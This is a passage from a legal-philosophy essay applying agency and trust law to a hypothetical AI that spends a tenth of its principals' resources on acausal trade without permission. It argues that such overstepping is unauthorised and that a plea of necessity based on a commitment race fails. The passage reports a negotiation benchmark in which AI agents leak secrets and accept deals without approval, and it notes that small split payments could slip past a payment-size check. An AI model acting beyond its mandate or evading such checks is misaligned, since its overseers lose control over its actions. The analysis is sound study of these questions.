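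### Circumstances that end authority

An agent can lose authority without receiving any message from the principal. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, actual authority ends not only when the principal revokes it but also when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". Suppose at four o'clock, while you are still on the phone, the assistant reads an email saying that tomorrow's meeting is off and nobody needs the document. She should not then spend $150 on sending it.

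The same rule would apply to an AI that had permission to trade. If the company approved the 10 units in January and a crop failure in March left millions of people short of food, the AI should conclude that the approval no longer holds, or at least stop and check. It should do the same if it comes to accept DiGiovanni's suggestion that its choices correlate mainly with those of agents who share its values. The company approved the trade because it expected something in return, and the AI would no longer expect that return.

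New circumstances can also add to an agent's authority by changing which acts are necessary. If a storm grounds the couriers' planes, the assistant may hire a driver, because her objective is the same and the usual means are unavailable. But an AI that has just become convinced of evidential decision theory has learned nothing about the company's wishes, and its ordinary means of promoting human values work as well as before.

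### Trusting an AI with everything or with one task

The company might avoid these questions by telling the AI to use its own judgement on whatever comes up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when it is rational to delegate that much. It considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its "reach" (which decision problems and options are open to it).

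In one example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob knows more than Alice because he learns one value that the box does not contain, but his own payoff from opening it is hers plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, Bob's choices bring Alice about 1.92, so she does slightly better by opening the box herself.

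Suppose Alice could either let Bob choose for her or choose for herself. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain technical assumptions, delegating is at least as good for her in every decision problem only if Bob prefers one act to another whenever she would prefer it after learning exactly what he believes and wants. This condition is very demanding, because a single pair of acts on which they would still differ violates it. For the company, the pair could be keeping the 10 units and giving them away. If the company would still rather keep them after hearing all of the AI's reasons, it should not give the AI unlimited authority.

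Delegating a bounded set of tasks requires much less. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three gambles, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each gamble is equally likely to come up, and both accept only those worth accepting, Alice averages about 0.67 alone and 1.9 if Bob acts for her. She would still gain by using Bob if he charged her a fee of 1. A company can reasonably let an AI buy electricity on similar terms, even if their values differ somewhat.

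Acausal trade also extends the AI's reach, because it gives the AI an option that its principals would probably never have used themselves. Herrmann and colleagues warn that greater reach can make things much worse if the new options are bad. They add that a principal can learn from repeated trials whether delegating is worthwhile, but that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A principal couldn't learn this way from acausal trade at all, because nobody sees the results.

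Their model also leaves out disagreement about decision theory. Both parties maximise expected utility, but neither is an evidential reasoner. An AI that reasoned evidentially might share all the company's values and beliefs about the world and still give away 10 units that the company would keep. The company would therefore have to agree with the AI's decision theory as well before trusting it with everything.

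### How well AI systems keep to a mandate

Researchers have also begun to test whether AI systems follow instructions that leave nothing to infer. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which has 1,764 scenarios in which an AI negotiates for a person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The scenarios pair each of 252 situations with seven tactics the other side might use, including false urgency and instructions hidden in its messages.

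The principal is a simple program that gives the AI a limit it must never go below and a higher figure at which it may accept at once. The AI has to ask before accepting any offer in between. In 30 per cent of the scenarios the principal tightens the limit partway through, and in 10 per cent no acceptable deal exists, so the AI should walk away. The counterparty's offers follow a fixed script that responds to what the AI does and reveals. If the AI discloses its limit, for example, the counterparty offers exactly that and won't move.

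Liu draws five duties from agency law: loyalty, obedience to actual authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. An AI achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome without breaching any of the first three. A careful rule-based program did this in 92 per cent of the 1,435 test scenarios. The success rates of the 17 open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. Of the 13,755 agreements these models reached, 48 per cent involved at least one breach. The rate was 18 per cent for the best model and 96 per cent for the worst.

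The models' most common failure was revealing the principal's limit, which most of them did far more often than they agreed to terms below it. They breached their authority, for example by accepting an offer without asking when they should have asked, in 2 to 23 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, so they did not exceed it in half of their deals. The results after a change of instructions are more relevant to section 3.09. Of the agreements reached after the principal had tightened the limit, 13 per cent satisfied only the old one. Those models had received the new limit in plain words, whereas an agent under section 3.09 sometimes has to notice without being told that its principal would no longer agree.

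The figures are little evidence of how the strongest AI systems would behave, because Liu tested no closed models from the leading companies and none with more than 120 billion parameters. To keep the format uniform, Liu also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that allow it and set it to low in OpenAI's two open-weight models. The scenarios are synthetic, each model played each one only once, and the scripted counterparty exploits mistakes more aggressively than today's language models usually do.

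Liu describes three related tests that examine other parts of the problem. In PrincipalBench, by Bojie Li and Noah Shi, another language model plays the counterparty and tries to extract private information from the AI. Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench scores the results and diligence of AI delegates that arrange meetings or trade in a marketplace. LoyaltyEval, which Inyoung Cheong developed at Consumer Reports, turns the Restatements and other legal sources into a handbook of loyalty rules and tests whether a language model acting as judge can spot violations. All three involve a counterparty or a user who is present in some form, and none, as Liu describes them, gives an AI a broad objective and checks whether it invents an extraordinary means of pursuing it.

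Liu also tested some remedies on one of the middling models. A checklist of fiduciary duties did not significantly change its faithful success. Code that blocked binding steps without the necessary approval prevented nearly all of the unauthorised agreements, but the model could still reveal secrets because the code did not read its messages. The company could protect the 100 units with similar code that holds any payment above a set size until a person approves it. But the AI could fund the project through small payments for computing time and electricity, which would all pass a check on the size of each payment alone.

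## Apparent authority when the counterparty sees no one

Even if the AI had no actual authority to spend the 10 units, the company may owe money to those the AI dealt with, just as Rachael owed the battery supplier. Sam bound her through what lawyers call apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, this exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations".

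Apparent authority rests on the third party's belief, as the H2O teaching text *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains, whereas actual authority rests on the agent's. Sam therefore had apparent authority without actual authority.

The supplier can hold Rachael to the order if it reasonably believed that Sam was authorised and that belief came from a manifestation by Rachael. She need not have spoken to the supplier. DeMott notes in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* (2014) that the current Restatement treats placing someone in a position as a manifestation if the position customarily carries authority of a particular scope. Rachael did this by making Sam general manager. The supplier's belief would not have been reasonable if it had heard about her instruction. The belief would not have come from Rachael's manifestation if the supplier had known nothing of Sam's job and trusted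 him only because he sounded confident.

Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If Rachael dismisses Sam on Monday and he orders more batteries on Tuesday, a supplier who has not heard about the dismissal can still hold her to the order. Under section 3.11, apparent authority ends only when it is no longer reasonable to believe that the agent is authorised.

### Why agents cannot authorise themselves

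English courts use a similar test, which Lord Justice Diplock set out in *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A property company had never appointed a managing director, but its board let one director act as if he held the post. He engaged a firm of architects, and the company had to pay them. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries and British territories, restated the test in 2019. Someone must have represented to the outsider that the agent had authority to make that kind of contract. That person must have had actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in that matter, and the representation must have led the outsider to make the contract. The company must also have had the legal capacity to make it. This last condition matters more for bodies such as states, whose ministers may appear to have power to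 borrow.

An agent cannot create apparent authority by claiming it, because the representation has to come from the principal's side. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)* (1986). Harald Magelssen was chartering manager of Mundogas, a gas-trading and shipping company. In 1980 some Danish shipowners were willing to buy a ship from Mundogas, but only if Mundogas hired it back for three years. Magelssen had authority to agree to the sale but not to the hire, and knew he could not get it. He conspired with the shipbroker, who told the buyers that Mundogas had specially approved the arrangement. Magelssen then signed a secret three-year charter at a minimum of $350,000 a month. Freight rates fell, Mundogas tried to return the ship in 1982, and the buyers sued on the charter.

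The buyers lost. They knew that a chartering manager had no general authority to make such an onerous contract, so Magelssen's job did not help them. They had relied on what the conspirators told them, and Mundogas's management had done nothing to suggest that it had approved this particular deal. Magelssen had twice signed charters beyond his usual powers with the company's approval, but the buyers had not known about them and so could not have relied on them.

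The trial judge had found for the buyers because Magelssen at least had apparent authority to tell them that Mundogas had approved. The appeal judges thought this most unlikely to be the law. An agent's false claim to have authority does not bind the principal, and it would be odd if it did so because the agent added that he had gone back and asked for it.

A narrow exception applies to someone whom the principal holds out as the person who announces its approvals. The Privy Council recognised it in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012) but held that it did not apply in the 2019 case, in which a director had agreed to sell a company's only asset. The buyer had inspected the bye-laws and knew that only the board could approve the sale, so it could not rely on the director's assurance that he had authority. Similarly, if the AI told an electricity supplier that the company had approved a purchase, the supplier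 could rely on that statement only if the company had set the AI up to give such confirmations.

### Estoppel and the hidden principal

English courts regard apparent authority as a form of estoppel, which stops people from denying something they led another person to act on. *Deemed Authority*, from legalguide.ie, quotes Lord Esher's 1892 statement that only a person who received the representation and acted on the faith of it can rely on the estoppel. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025), a model instruction for juries in American federal courts, also requires the outsider to have relied on the appearance of authority to their detriment. Section 2.03 does not mention detriment, so on its wording the supplier could hold Rachael to the order before loading any batteries.

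The American Law Institute keeps estoppel as a separate rule, in section 2.05, for people who have made no manifestation. Suppose a stranger sits in Rachael's office every morning placing orders, and Rachael notices but does nothing. She may still be liable to a supplier who delivers tyres on the strength of his order, because she knew suppliers would think he was acting for her and took no reasonable steps to correct them. Someone who intentionally or carelessly causes that false belief may also be liable.

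Sometimes the outsider does not know that there is a principal. In *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1893), a supplier sought payment for cigars he had sold on credit to the manager of a hotel. The manager appeared to own the hotel, and the real owners had forbidden him to buy cigars on credit. The supplier had never heard of the owners, so they could not have represented anything to him about the manager's powers, but the court still made them pay. Mr Justice Wills reasoned that otherwise a secret limit on the agent's authority would defeat the supplier's claim whenever the principal stayed hidden.

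Lawyers have never been comfortable with this result. In *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant* (1901), Lord Lindley explained that a hidden principal can sue and be sued on an authorised contract because the contract is really the principal's own. That does not explain why the hotel's owners had to pay for something they had forbidden. Rogers (2004), in *A Case harshly treated?*, reports that later judges had mostly distinguished or ignored the decision against the hotel's owners, though none had overruled it. Fridman, in an article summarised in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 5 Further reading*, urged English courts to follow Canadian courts and declare it defunct.

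American lawyers once had a general theory for such cases. DeMott, who studied the minutes of the first Restatement's drafting meetings, recounts that in the 1920s the drafters used the term "third bottle" for cases in which a principal was liable although the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority. They debated the example of a grocery manager who is told not to buy sugar but buys some from a seller who has never heard of the shop. Floyd Mechem, who was in charge of the draft, thought the grocer should not have to pay, but Warren Seavey, who succeeded him, disagreed. In a similar example with a hidden owner, Seavey argued that whoever controls a business and benefits from it should be liable for its expected consequences.

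The second Restatement, published in 1958, named this "inherent agency power" and derived it solely from the agency relationship. The doctrine was hard to limit. In 2000 an Indiana court used it to hold a company to a contract its president had made, although the other side knew from earlier dealings that such contracts needed the board's approval. The third Restatement abandoned the doctrine, which in DeMott's view had never justified holding the principal liable.

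That leaves the narrower rule in section 2.06, under which a hidden principal cannot rely on instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have expected if the principal had been known. The hotel's owners would still have to pay for cigars, but probably not for a racehorse.

Of these rules, section 2.06 comes closest to the AI's situation. A distant civilisation that models the AI may see only a system in control of resources and never consider the people it acts for. But the rule protects only reasonable expectations about such an agent's powers. A supplier can reasonably expect a hotel's manager to buy cigars, because hotels sell them. An agent managing humanity's resources would not normally give a tenth of those resources to other civilisations. Seavey's broader principle would not help the civilisation either, because it applies to someone who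 both controls the business and benefits from it. Here the company has control, but humanity is supposed to benefit.

### When the agent has to pay

An outsider who cannot hold the principal to a contract can often recover from the agent. In *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent agreed to lease out a farm, honestly but wrongly believing that the owner had authorised him to do so. The would-be tenant recovered his losses from the agent's estate. The court treated the agent as having promised that he had the authority he claimed, a promise lawyers call a warranty of authority.

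Section 6.10 of the Restatement contains the same rule, and the outsider can recover even the profit expected from the contract. The outsider has no such claim if the principal later adopts the contract, if the agent made clear that he was not vouching for his authority, or if the outsider knew that the agent had no authority.

Good intentions do not protect an agent from liability. Estates Gazette reports the case of a solicitor who took a risk to help his clients with the sale of a house and had to pay damages. The judge, who was "less than happy" with the result, measured the loss by the house's value at the date of judgment, which was considerably higher than on the day the sale should have gone through. In another case in Estates Gazette, a man who had held himself out as agent for one company later said he had been acting for a different one. He was personally liable for the agreed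 commission.

Since the AI has no assets, a warranty would be worth something only if the company backed it. The distant civilisations would have trouble claiming one anyway, because the AI never told them anything. Local suppliers need one less if they can hold the company to the purchases.

### Contracts made by software

Two programs can usually make a contract even if no human knew what they were doing. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows this, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces the section as state law. Every American state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. According to the official commentary, the necessary human intention comes from the way people program and use the machine. The federal statute on electronic signatures has a similar rule,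 but the law firm Baker McKenzie points out that it applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts therefore still have to decide when a program's action is attributable to that person.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text for countries to enact. Article 7, published with commentary in UNCITRAL (2025), attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. The commentary suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who gained from the action. It also states that attribution does not determine liability or displace agency law.

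Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Businesses whose systems often deal with each other can also agree on such matters beforehand. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* provides for a framework agreement that sets the rules for later automated deals.

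These rules would make the company pay for the electricity the AI buys. The company deployed the AI, and a utility that sells power at the normal price has no reason to suspect anything, even if the power is for a project nobody authorised. If the AI offered a hundred times the normal price because of a misplaced decimal point, the utility ought to realise that the company did not expect this, and article 8 would let the company refuse.

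*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision about an AI system's promises, did not concern apparent authority. In that Civil Resolution Tribunal case, a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a traveller could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page of the site, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a refund.

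The Canadian tribunal read Air Canada's defence as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and caused Moffatt a loss through reasonable reliance on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Because Air Canada was liable for its own carelessness, the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had authority to grant a discount. Hedley (2024), in a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that this was a low-level decision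 with rather superficial analysis.

Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* (2026), goes further than the tribunal and argues that apparent authority should bind businesses to what their chatbots promise, because businesses give them official branding and a customer-service role. Hinojosa discusses a social media post about a customer who spent an hour persuading a small British firm's chatbot to increase a discount. The chatbot produced a code for 80 per cent off, the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the owner cancelled it. Apparent authority would probably not have made that order binding, because someone who has to argue for an hour to get 80 per cent off has good reason to doubt that the shop has agreed to it.

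Few American decisions yet deal expressly with AI agents, as Baker McKenzie noted in 2026. In one early case, an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser that shopped through customers' accounts. A district court issued a preliminary injunction and rejected the argument that an AI necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter a platform. The injunction is on hold pending an appeal, and the case concerns access to computers, not the power to bind anyone. A recent California statute, which is closer to the tribunal's reasoning in *Moffatt*, bars those who develop, modify or use an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

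### Could a prediction bind humanity?

The distant civilisations are in a very different position from the utility or Moffatt, because they have received no order and read no website. Anyone who thinks that humanity is nevertheless bound to them has to treat the building of the AI as the representation. The argument would go like this:

1. By building the AI and giving it control of 100 units, humanity has represented that the AI is authorised to use them.
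2. A distant civilisation that is good enough at prediction can foresee this, and so the representation reaches it without any signal.
3. The civilisation therefore reasonably believes that the AI has authority to trade.
4. It relies on that belief by spending resources on human ends.
5. A principal must honour a deal when its own representation has led an outsider to rely on an agent in this way, so humanity must honour this one.

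The last step is a fair statement of the ordinary law, and the difficulties lie in the steps before it.

Conduct can be a representation, as when Rachael gave Sam his job. But a job indicates something about authority because people know what such jobs involve, and outsiders have no custom from which to infer what an AI in charge of 100 units may do. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed a rule that a system's design and the circumstances of its use could reveal its user's state of mind, but left it out so that judges could decide what was relevant in each case. Design may still be good evidence. A company that trains an AI to look for acausal trades reveals much more about its wishes than one whose AI unexpectedly concludes that it should make them.

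On Diplock's test, even a clear representation would have to come from someone with actual authority to manage the principal's business. The company's board could make a representation for the company, but nobody has that authority for humanity, so at most the company would be bound.

Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, apparent agency can never arise from the agent's acts alone. Much of what the civilisation foresees is that the AI will be inclined to trade. If that inclination were enough to create apparent authority, an AI could enlarge its powers by becoming the kind of agent that others expect to trade.

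A representation must also reach the counterparty, and it is doubtful that a prediction meets this requirement. The battery supplier believes that Sam is authorised because Rachael promoted him, whereas the civilisation's belief comes from a model of what species like ours tend to do, which nothing that happens on Earth can affect. Suppose a tyre dealer abroad, who has never heard of Rachael, works out that a town the size of hers must have a service station whose manager buys tyres, and sends a set. Rachael has not induced the dealer to send them, even if the dealer's reasoning is excellent.

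A defender of the argument could answer that the Restatement only requires the belief to be "traceable" to a manifestation, and that a sufficiently accurate prediction tracks what we do. If humans had been the kind of species that never builds such an AI, a perfect predictor would have known it. But our conduct is only correlated with the prediction and doesn't cause it, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about how much such correlations should matter. English courts would almost certainly require a causal link, since the representation must have induced the contract. The defence is even weaker for cooperation by correlated decisions, where the civilisation may have no belief about our AI in particular, let alone about its permissions.

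Even if the civilisation forecasts the AI's behaviour perfectly, apparent authority requires a belief about what the AI is allowed to do, not just about what it will do. A battery salesman may know Sam well enough to be sure that he will order on Friday whatever Rachael says, but that gives the salesman no reason to think Rachael agrees. Showing that advanced AIs throughout the universe often make acausal trades would not help either, because they might often do so without permission.

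The better the civilisation is at predicting, the weaker its claim. Apparent authority is useful in ordinary commerce because outsiders can see a manager's job but not the manager's private instructions. Anyone predicting the AI in detail must consider its instructions, because they help determine what it does. The civilisation is then like the buyer who had read the company's bye-laws. If the instructions permit the trade, the AI has actual authority and the civilisation doesn't need to rely on apparent authority. If they don't, the civilisation can know that. An honest mistake is still possible when the instructions are as vague as "promote human values", but a civilisation that interprets them has the same reasons for doubt as the AI. A poor predictor could be mistaken more easily, but it would have less reason to trade.

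Reliance raises a different problem. Courts hold Rachael to the order largely to protect the supplier, who would otherwise have sent batteries for nothing. If the civilisation's forecast is correct, it already includes whatever people do on discovering the trade, so they cannot disappoint the civilisation by disowning it. If the forecast is wrong, nobody here caused the mistake. Estoppel under section 2.05 would not help the civilisation, because people cannot carelessly cause a belief in someone they cannot affect. They cannot send a correction either. The closest they could come is a public rule that AIs have no authority to make such trades, and a civilisation able to foresee the trade should also be able to foresee the rule.

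A moral reply starts from a case in which the civilisation correctly foresaw the AI's decision but not that people would discover the project and stop it halfway. It has already given up a great deal for human ends because it expected the AI to do its part. It will never learn what happened, but that doesn't seem to excuse us, any more than a friend's death excuses us from a promise we made to her. On this view, reliance matters because someone made a sacrifice based on what we were going to do. The law requires a representation only because, among people who can meet, that is a practical way to tell whose reliance was justified.

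This reply shows that someone could be let down without ever finding out. However, the promise to the friend binds us because we made it, and predicting people's behaviour does not normally give anyone a claim on them. Someone who opens a café beside a factory, correctly expecting the workers to want lunch, cannot complain if the factory later moves away. The civilisation deserves more sympathy than the café owner, since it made its sacrifice partly for our benefit. That may be a reason for people to finish the project once they know about it, if they are convinced that the civilisation exists and has done its part. But they would be choosing to adopt the trade, and until they do, the AI's decision has not bound them to it.

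## Asking first, acting in an emergency, and approval afterwards

The company can adopt the trade after learning of it, just as Rachael could decide she wanted the batteries after all. It could also have agreed beforehand if the AI had asked. In a few situations where nobody can reach the principal in time, the law even excuses an agent who acts without asking. An AI that wants to go beyond its mandate might hope to rely on any of these.

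### What the AI would have to disclose

A nod from the principal is enough permission for an ordinary purchase. The AI needs more than that to spend the 10 units, because it wants to spend them on something that distant civilisations value. Section 8.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement forbids an agent to use the principal's property for a third party's purposes, and section 8.06 sets out what kind of consent lifts that ban.

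Suppose Sam wants to buy the station's tyres from a firm he partly owns. Section 8.06 requires him to act in good faith and deal fairly when he asks for Rachael's approval. He must tell her every material fact that he knows or should know would reasonably affect her judgement, unless she has indicated that she already knows it or doesn't want to hear it. If he knows that another dealer is cheaper, he has to say so. Rachael must also approve either a specific order or a type of order that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of his job. Telling him to "buy whatever you think best" does not cover buying from his own firm. DeMott's *Ratification* contrasts this specific approval with the general consent that "lurks" behind an agent's everyday dealings and need not mention any particular deal.

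When asking for approval, the AI would have to disclose that the trade costs a tenth of the fund, that nobody will ever observe a return, and that most specialists in decision theory reject the reasoning behind it. It would also have to pass on doubts from people who take that reasoning seriously, such as DiGiovanni's suggestion that the AI's choices may correlate mainly with those of like-minded agents. Without this information, many managers would say yes to a truthful report that the AI had found a way to cooperate with other civilisations and expected a net gain for human values. A standing permission to cooperate with anyone it likes would probably be too vague, unless such trades had become a normal part of its work.

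### Consent for people who cannot speak for themselves

If the company is in a trustee's position, its own consent is not enough, because it holds the property for others, many of them children and many more not yet born. Family trusts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for American states, sometimes lets one person consent for another. Its text appears in the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111* (2001). A parent can usually bind a minor or unborn child. Someone with a "substantially identical interest" can bind a person who is unborn or who cannot be identified or found. If no suitable person is available, a court can appoint a representative.

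A parent or a person with the same interest can do this only if they have no conflict of interest with the person they represent. Suppose a fund pays its income to a widow for life and then passes to her grandchildren. She cannot consent for unborn grandchildren to a risky, high-income investment, because she would enjoy the income and they would bear any loss. The living might have a similar conflict with future generations over the 10 units. If the AI spends money that would have gone on this year's hospitals, the living bear most of the cost and have little reason to approve it too easily. But if it uses up a store of energy meant to last for centuries, their descendants need their own representative.

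In England, the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets a court agree to changes in a trust on behalf of children and the unborn, provided they will benefit. The court generally cannot agree for a competent adult who refuses. Under the American code, a representative's consent likewise does not bind a person who objects before it takes effect. These methods allow consent on behalf of people who can't give it themselves, but they don't let a majority give away what belongs to a minority that objects.

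No proposal about distant civilisations would win the agreement of every living adult. That is another reason to treat the fund as a charitable trust, where the attorney general has the rights of a beneficiary and can speak for the public. Even then, the code lets interested people agree out of court to give a trustee a new power only if the agreement does not violate a material purpose of the trust. A project of no direct use to humans might violate the purpose of a fund for humans, depending on whether one believes humans will get anything in return.

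### Asking a court about a momentous decision

Trustees who face an unusually large decision can go to court before they act. The American code allows them to request instructions. In England the leading account is Mr Justice Hart's in *Public Trustee v Cooper*, reported in 2001. Trustees sometimes ask the court what their powers are, and sometimes hand over the whole decision, for instance because they have a conflict of interest. Others know they have the power and have decided to use it, but want the court's blessing because the decision is momentous. The judge then checks that they do have the power, that they formed their view in good faith, that reasonable trustees could have reached it, and that no conflict of interest tainted the decision. The judge does not decide what would be best. A blessing protects the trustees against later complaints from beneficiaries, as long as they told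 the court everything relevant.

The company would be wise to seek the court's blessing before letting an AI give up a tenth of the fund. The judge would have to decide whether reasonable trustees could stake that much on a minority answer to Newcomb's problem, but would not have to solve the problem. The judge seems likely to refuse, but asking would at least let someone independent of the AI and the company examine the reasoning.

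In *F v West Berkshire* (1989), the House of Lords considered whether doctors could sterilise a 36-year-old woman who lacked the mental capacity to consent. Lord Griffiths thought this irreversible operation should be unlawful without the High Court's consent, and admitted that this would be new law. The other judges did not think they could go so far, so he accepted as "second best" a procedure in which doctors ask the court to declare the operation lawful.

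### Acting without permission

In the same case, Lord Goff explained when someone may act for another person without that person's consent. For example, a man who drags a stranger out of the path of a vehicle does no wrong. It must be necessary to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person, and the action must be one that a reasonable person would take in that person's best interests. Nobody may intervene against the person's known wishes, or when someone more appropriate is available and willing.

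An emergency is a common reason for acting, but Lord Goff did not think it essential. Roman law let a neighbour manage the affairs of an owner who was away for a long time. Whether the person will be able to answer later matters more. A surgeon treating an unconscious accident victim should do only what is reasonably required before the patient wakes and can decide about the rest. If a stroke has left someone permanently unable to communicate, there is no point in waiting, and carers may do whatever the patient's interests call for.

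The commercial doctrine, agency of necessity, is narrower because the agent claims to commit the principal to contracts with outsiders. It developed for ships' captains, who could be months from home when a cargo began to rot. Lord Sumption wrote in the UK Supreme Court case *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012) that the doctrine, so far as it is coherent at all, covers emergency steps taken solely for the cargo's benefit when it is impossible to reach the owners. He also quoted a Victorian judge's warning that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs".

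Lawyers often cite the House of Lords' *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981) for these conditions, although the salvors in that case won without meeting them. A ship carrying wheat to India ran onto a reef in the South China Sea. The salvors took some 15,400 tonnes of the wheat to Manila and paid to store it under cover, because it would soon have spoiled in the open. The cargo's owner knew where the wheat was but gave no instructions, and later refused to pay $110,982 of the storage costs, arguing that the salvors could have contacted it at any time. The judges held that this mattered only if an agent was trying to bind the owner to an outsider. The salvors had hired the storage in their own name and were only claiming their expenses. Because they had to look after the wheat while they held it, the owner had to pay the reasonable cost of doing so.

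An AI could rely on either rule in an ordinary crisis. If a flood threatened a warehouse holding some of the 100 units and nobody at the company answered, the AI should hire lorries to move the goods, and the company should pay.

The plea of necessity failed in *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* (1924). A fur dealer in Bucharest had bought skins from a London firm. When German forces occupied Romania during the First World War, the firm could neither deliver the skins nor contact him, so it sold them to others. After the war he asked for his skins, and the firm pleaded necessity. Mr Justice McCardie was willing to extend the doctrine. Vollans's *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* quotes his view that the common law "must grow with the development of the nation". But the firm still lost. Being unable to contact the dealer did not entitle it to sell skins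 it could have kept in cold storage, and the judge did not accept that it had sold them in good faith for the dealer's benefit.

### Whether a race to commit is an emergency

The AI's managers are easy to reach and its resources will keep, so it would need an unusual reason for urgency. One possible reason is that other civilisations could commit first, since an early commitment can be an advantage in bargaining. If two drivers are heading for each other and each wants the other to swerve, the one who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins. Similarly, a civilisation might commit itself irrevocably to taking most of the gains from any trade, leaving those who predict this to accept the remainder or get nothing. A contest to commit first is known as a commitment race. Civilisations that cannot contact each other have no shared clock, so being first means settling one's policy before considering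 the other side's. An AI that believed it was in such a race might think it could not wait to ask the company.

In *Implications of ECL*, an essay on the practical implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds, Finnveden sees this haste as a danger in itself. He would leave most questions about what humanity should eventually do to the future, because people will then know much more about what other civilisations value. He sees only a few ways humanity might do irreversible damage before then, and one is unwise commitments by people who believe they are in a race. He calls a premature commitment a gamble that may win a better bargaining position but risks a lower payoff for everyone, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw away their steering wheels. He also raises the possibility of keeping early AI systems away from such questions until both they and humans can handle them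 better.

The AI's plea of necessity fails Lord Goff's first requirement because the company can answer. The AI might reply that consulting managers would lose the race, since they would want to think about what others might do before committing to anything. But then it is choosing not to ask because the people in charge would deliberate. Necessity applies only when the principal cannot answer, so the prospect of a slow or unwelcome answer does not excuse the AI from asking.

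Humanity has no single voice and perhaps never will, which might make it seem like the stroke patient. But the company, a court or a government is available to decide, and each is a more appropriate decision-maker than the AI. If Finnveden is right that later generations will understand these matters better, humanity is more like the unconscious patient who will wake up, and the AI should do only what cannot wait. For example, it could set 10 units aside so that people could still make the trade if they came to believe in it.

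If early commitment does bring an advantage, people who wait will lose it, though Finnveden describes his essay as speculative. The master of a ship could point to a cargo that was going bad, but the AI's deadline comes from the same disputed theory as the trade, and nobody could check afterwards whether the deadline had existed.

Finnveden mentions another pressure to hurry. Evidential decision theorists can influence only what they have not yet learned about, so learning more can reduce their influence, as the postal worker's prediction did in Oesterheld's game. That might be a reason for an AI to avoid finding out too much about distant civilisations, but not to avoid asking the company for permission, because asking reveals nothing about what those civilisations have done.

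The race also matters much less when AIs cooperate through correlated decisions, because there is no bargain to win. If similar AIs elsewhere face the same choice, then by the AI's own reasoning, its decision to ask first is evidence that they will do the same. All of them would lose a little time, and some would avoid a mistake.

### How ratification works

A principal who was never asked can still approve an act afterwards. Section 4.01 of the Restatement, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, defines ratification as affirming another's earlier act, so that it takes effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. If Rachael writes to the supplier that she is happy with the batteries, she has ratified Sam's order.

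She can also ratify it without writing to anyone. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, concludes from the Court's cases that principals who know the material facts ratify an act if they approve it, try to take advantage of it or wait too long to express disapproval. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, is stricter and requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with complete knowledge of all relevant events.

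The approval must clearly refer to the act. DeMott describes a Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a man injured in a car accident hired a lawyer, who settled the claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by accepting the same sum. The court rejected this argument because nothing he had signed indicated that taking the fund's money would approve the deal.

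A principal generally cannot ratify the attractive part of a deal and reject the rest, because the third party never agreed to that part alone. Ratifying a deal also makes the principal responsible for how the agent obtained it. If Sam had won a discount by lying to the supplier about how many batteries the station sells, Rachael could not keep the discount while denying responsibility for the lie.

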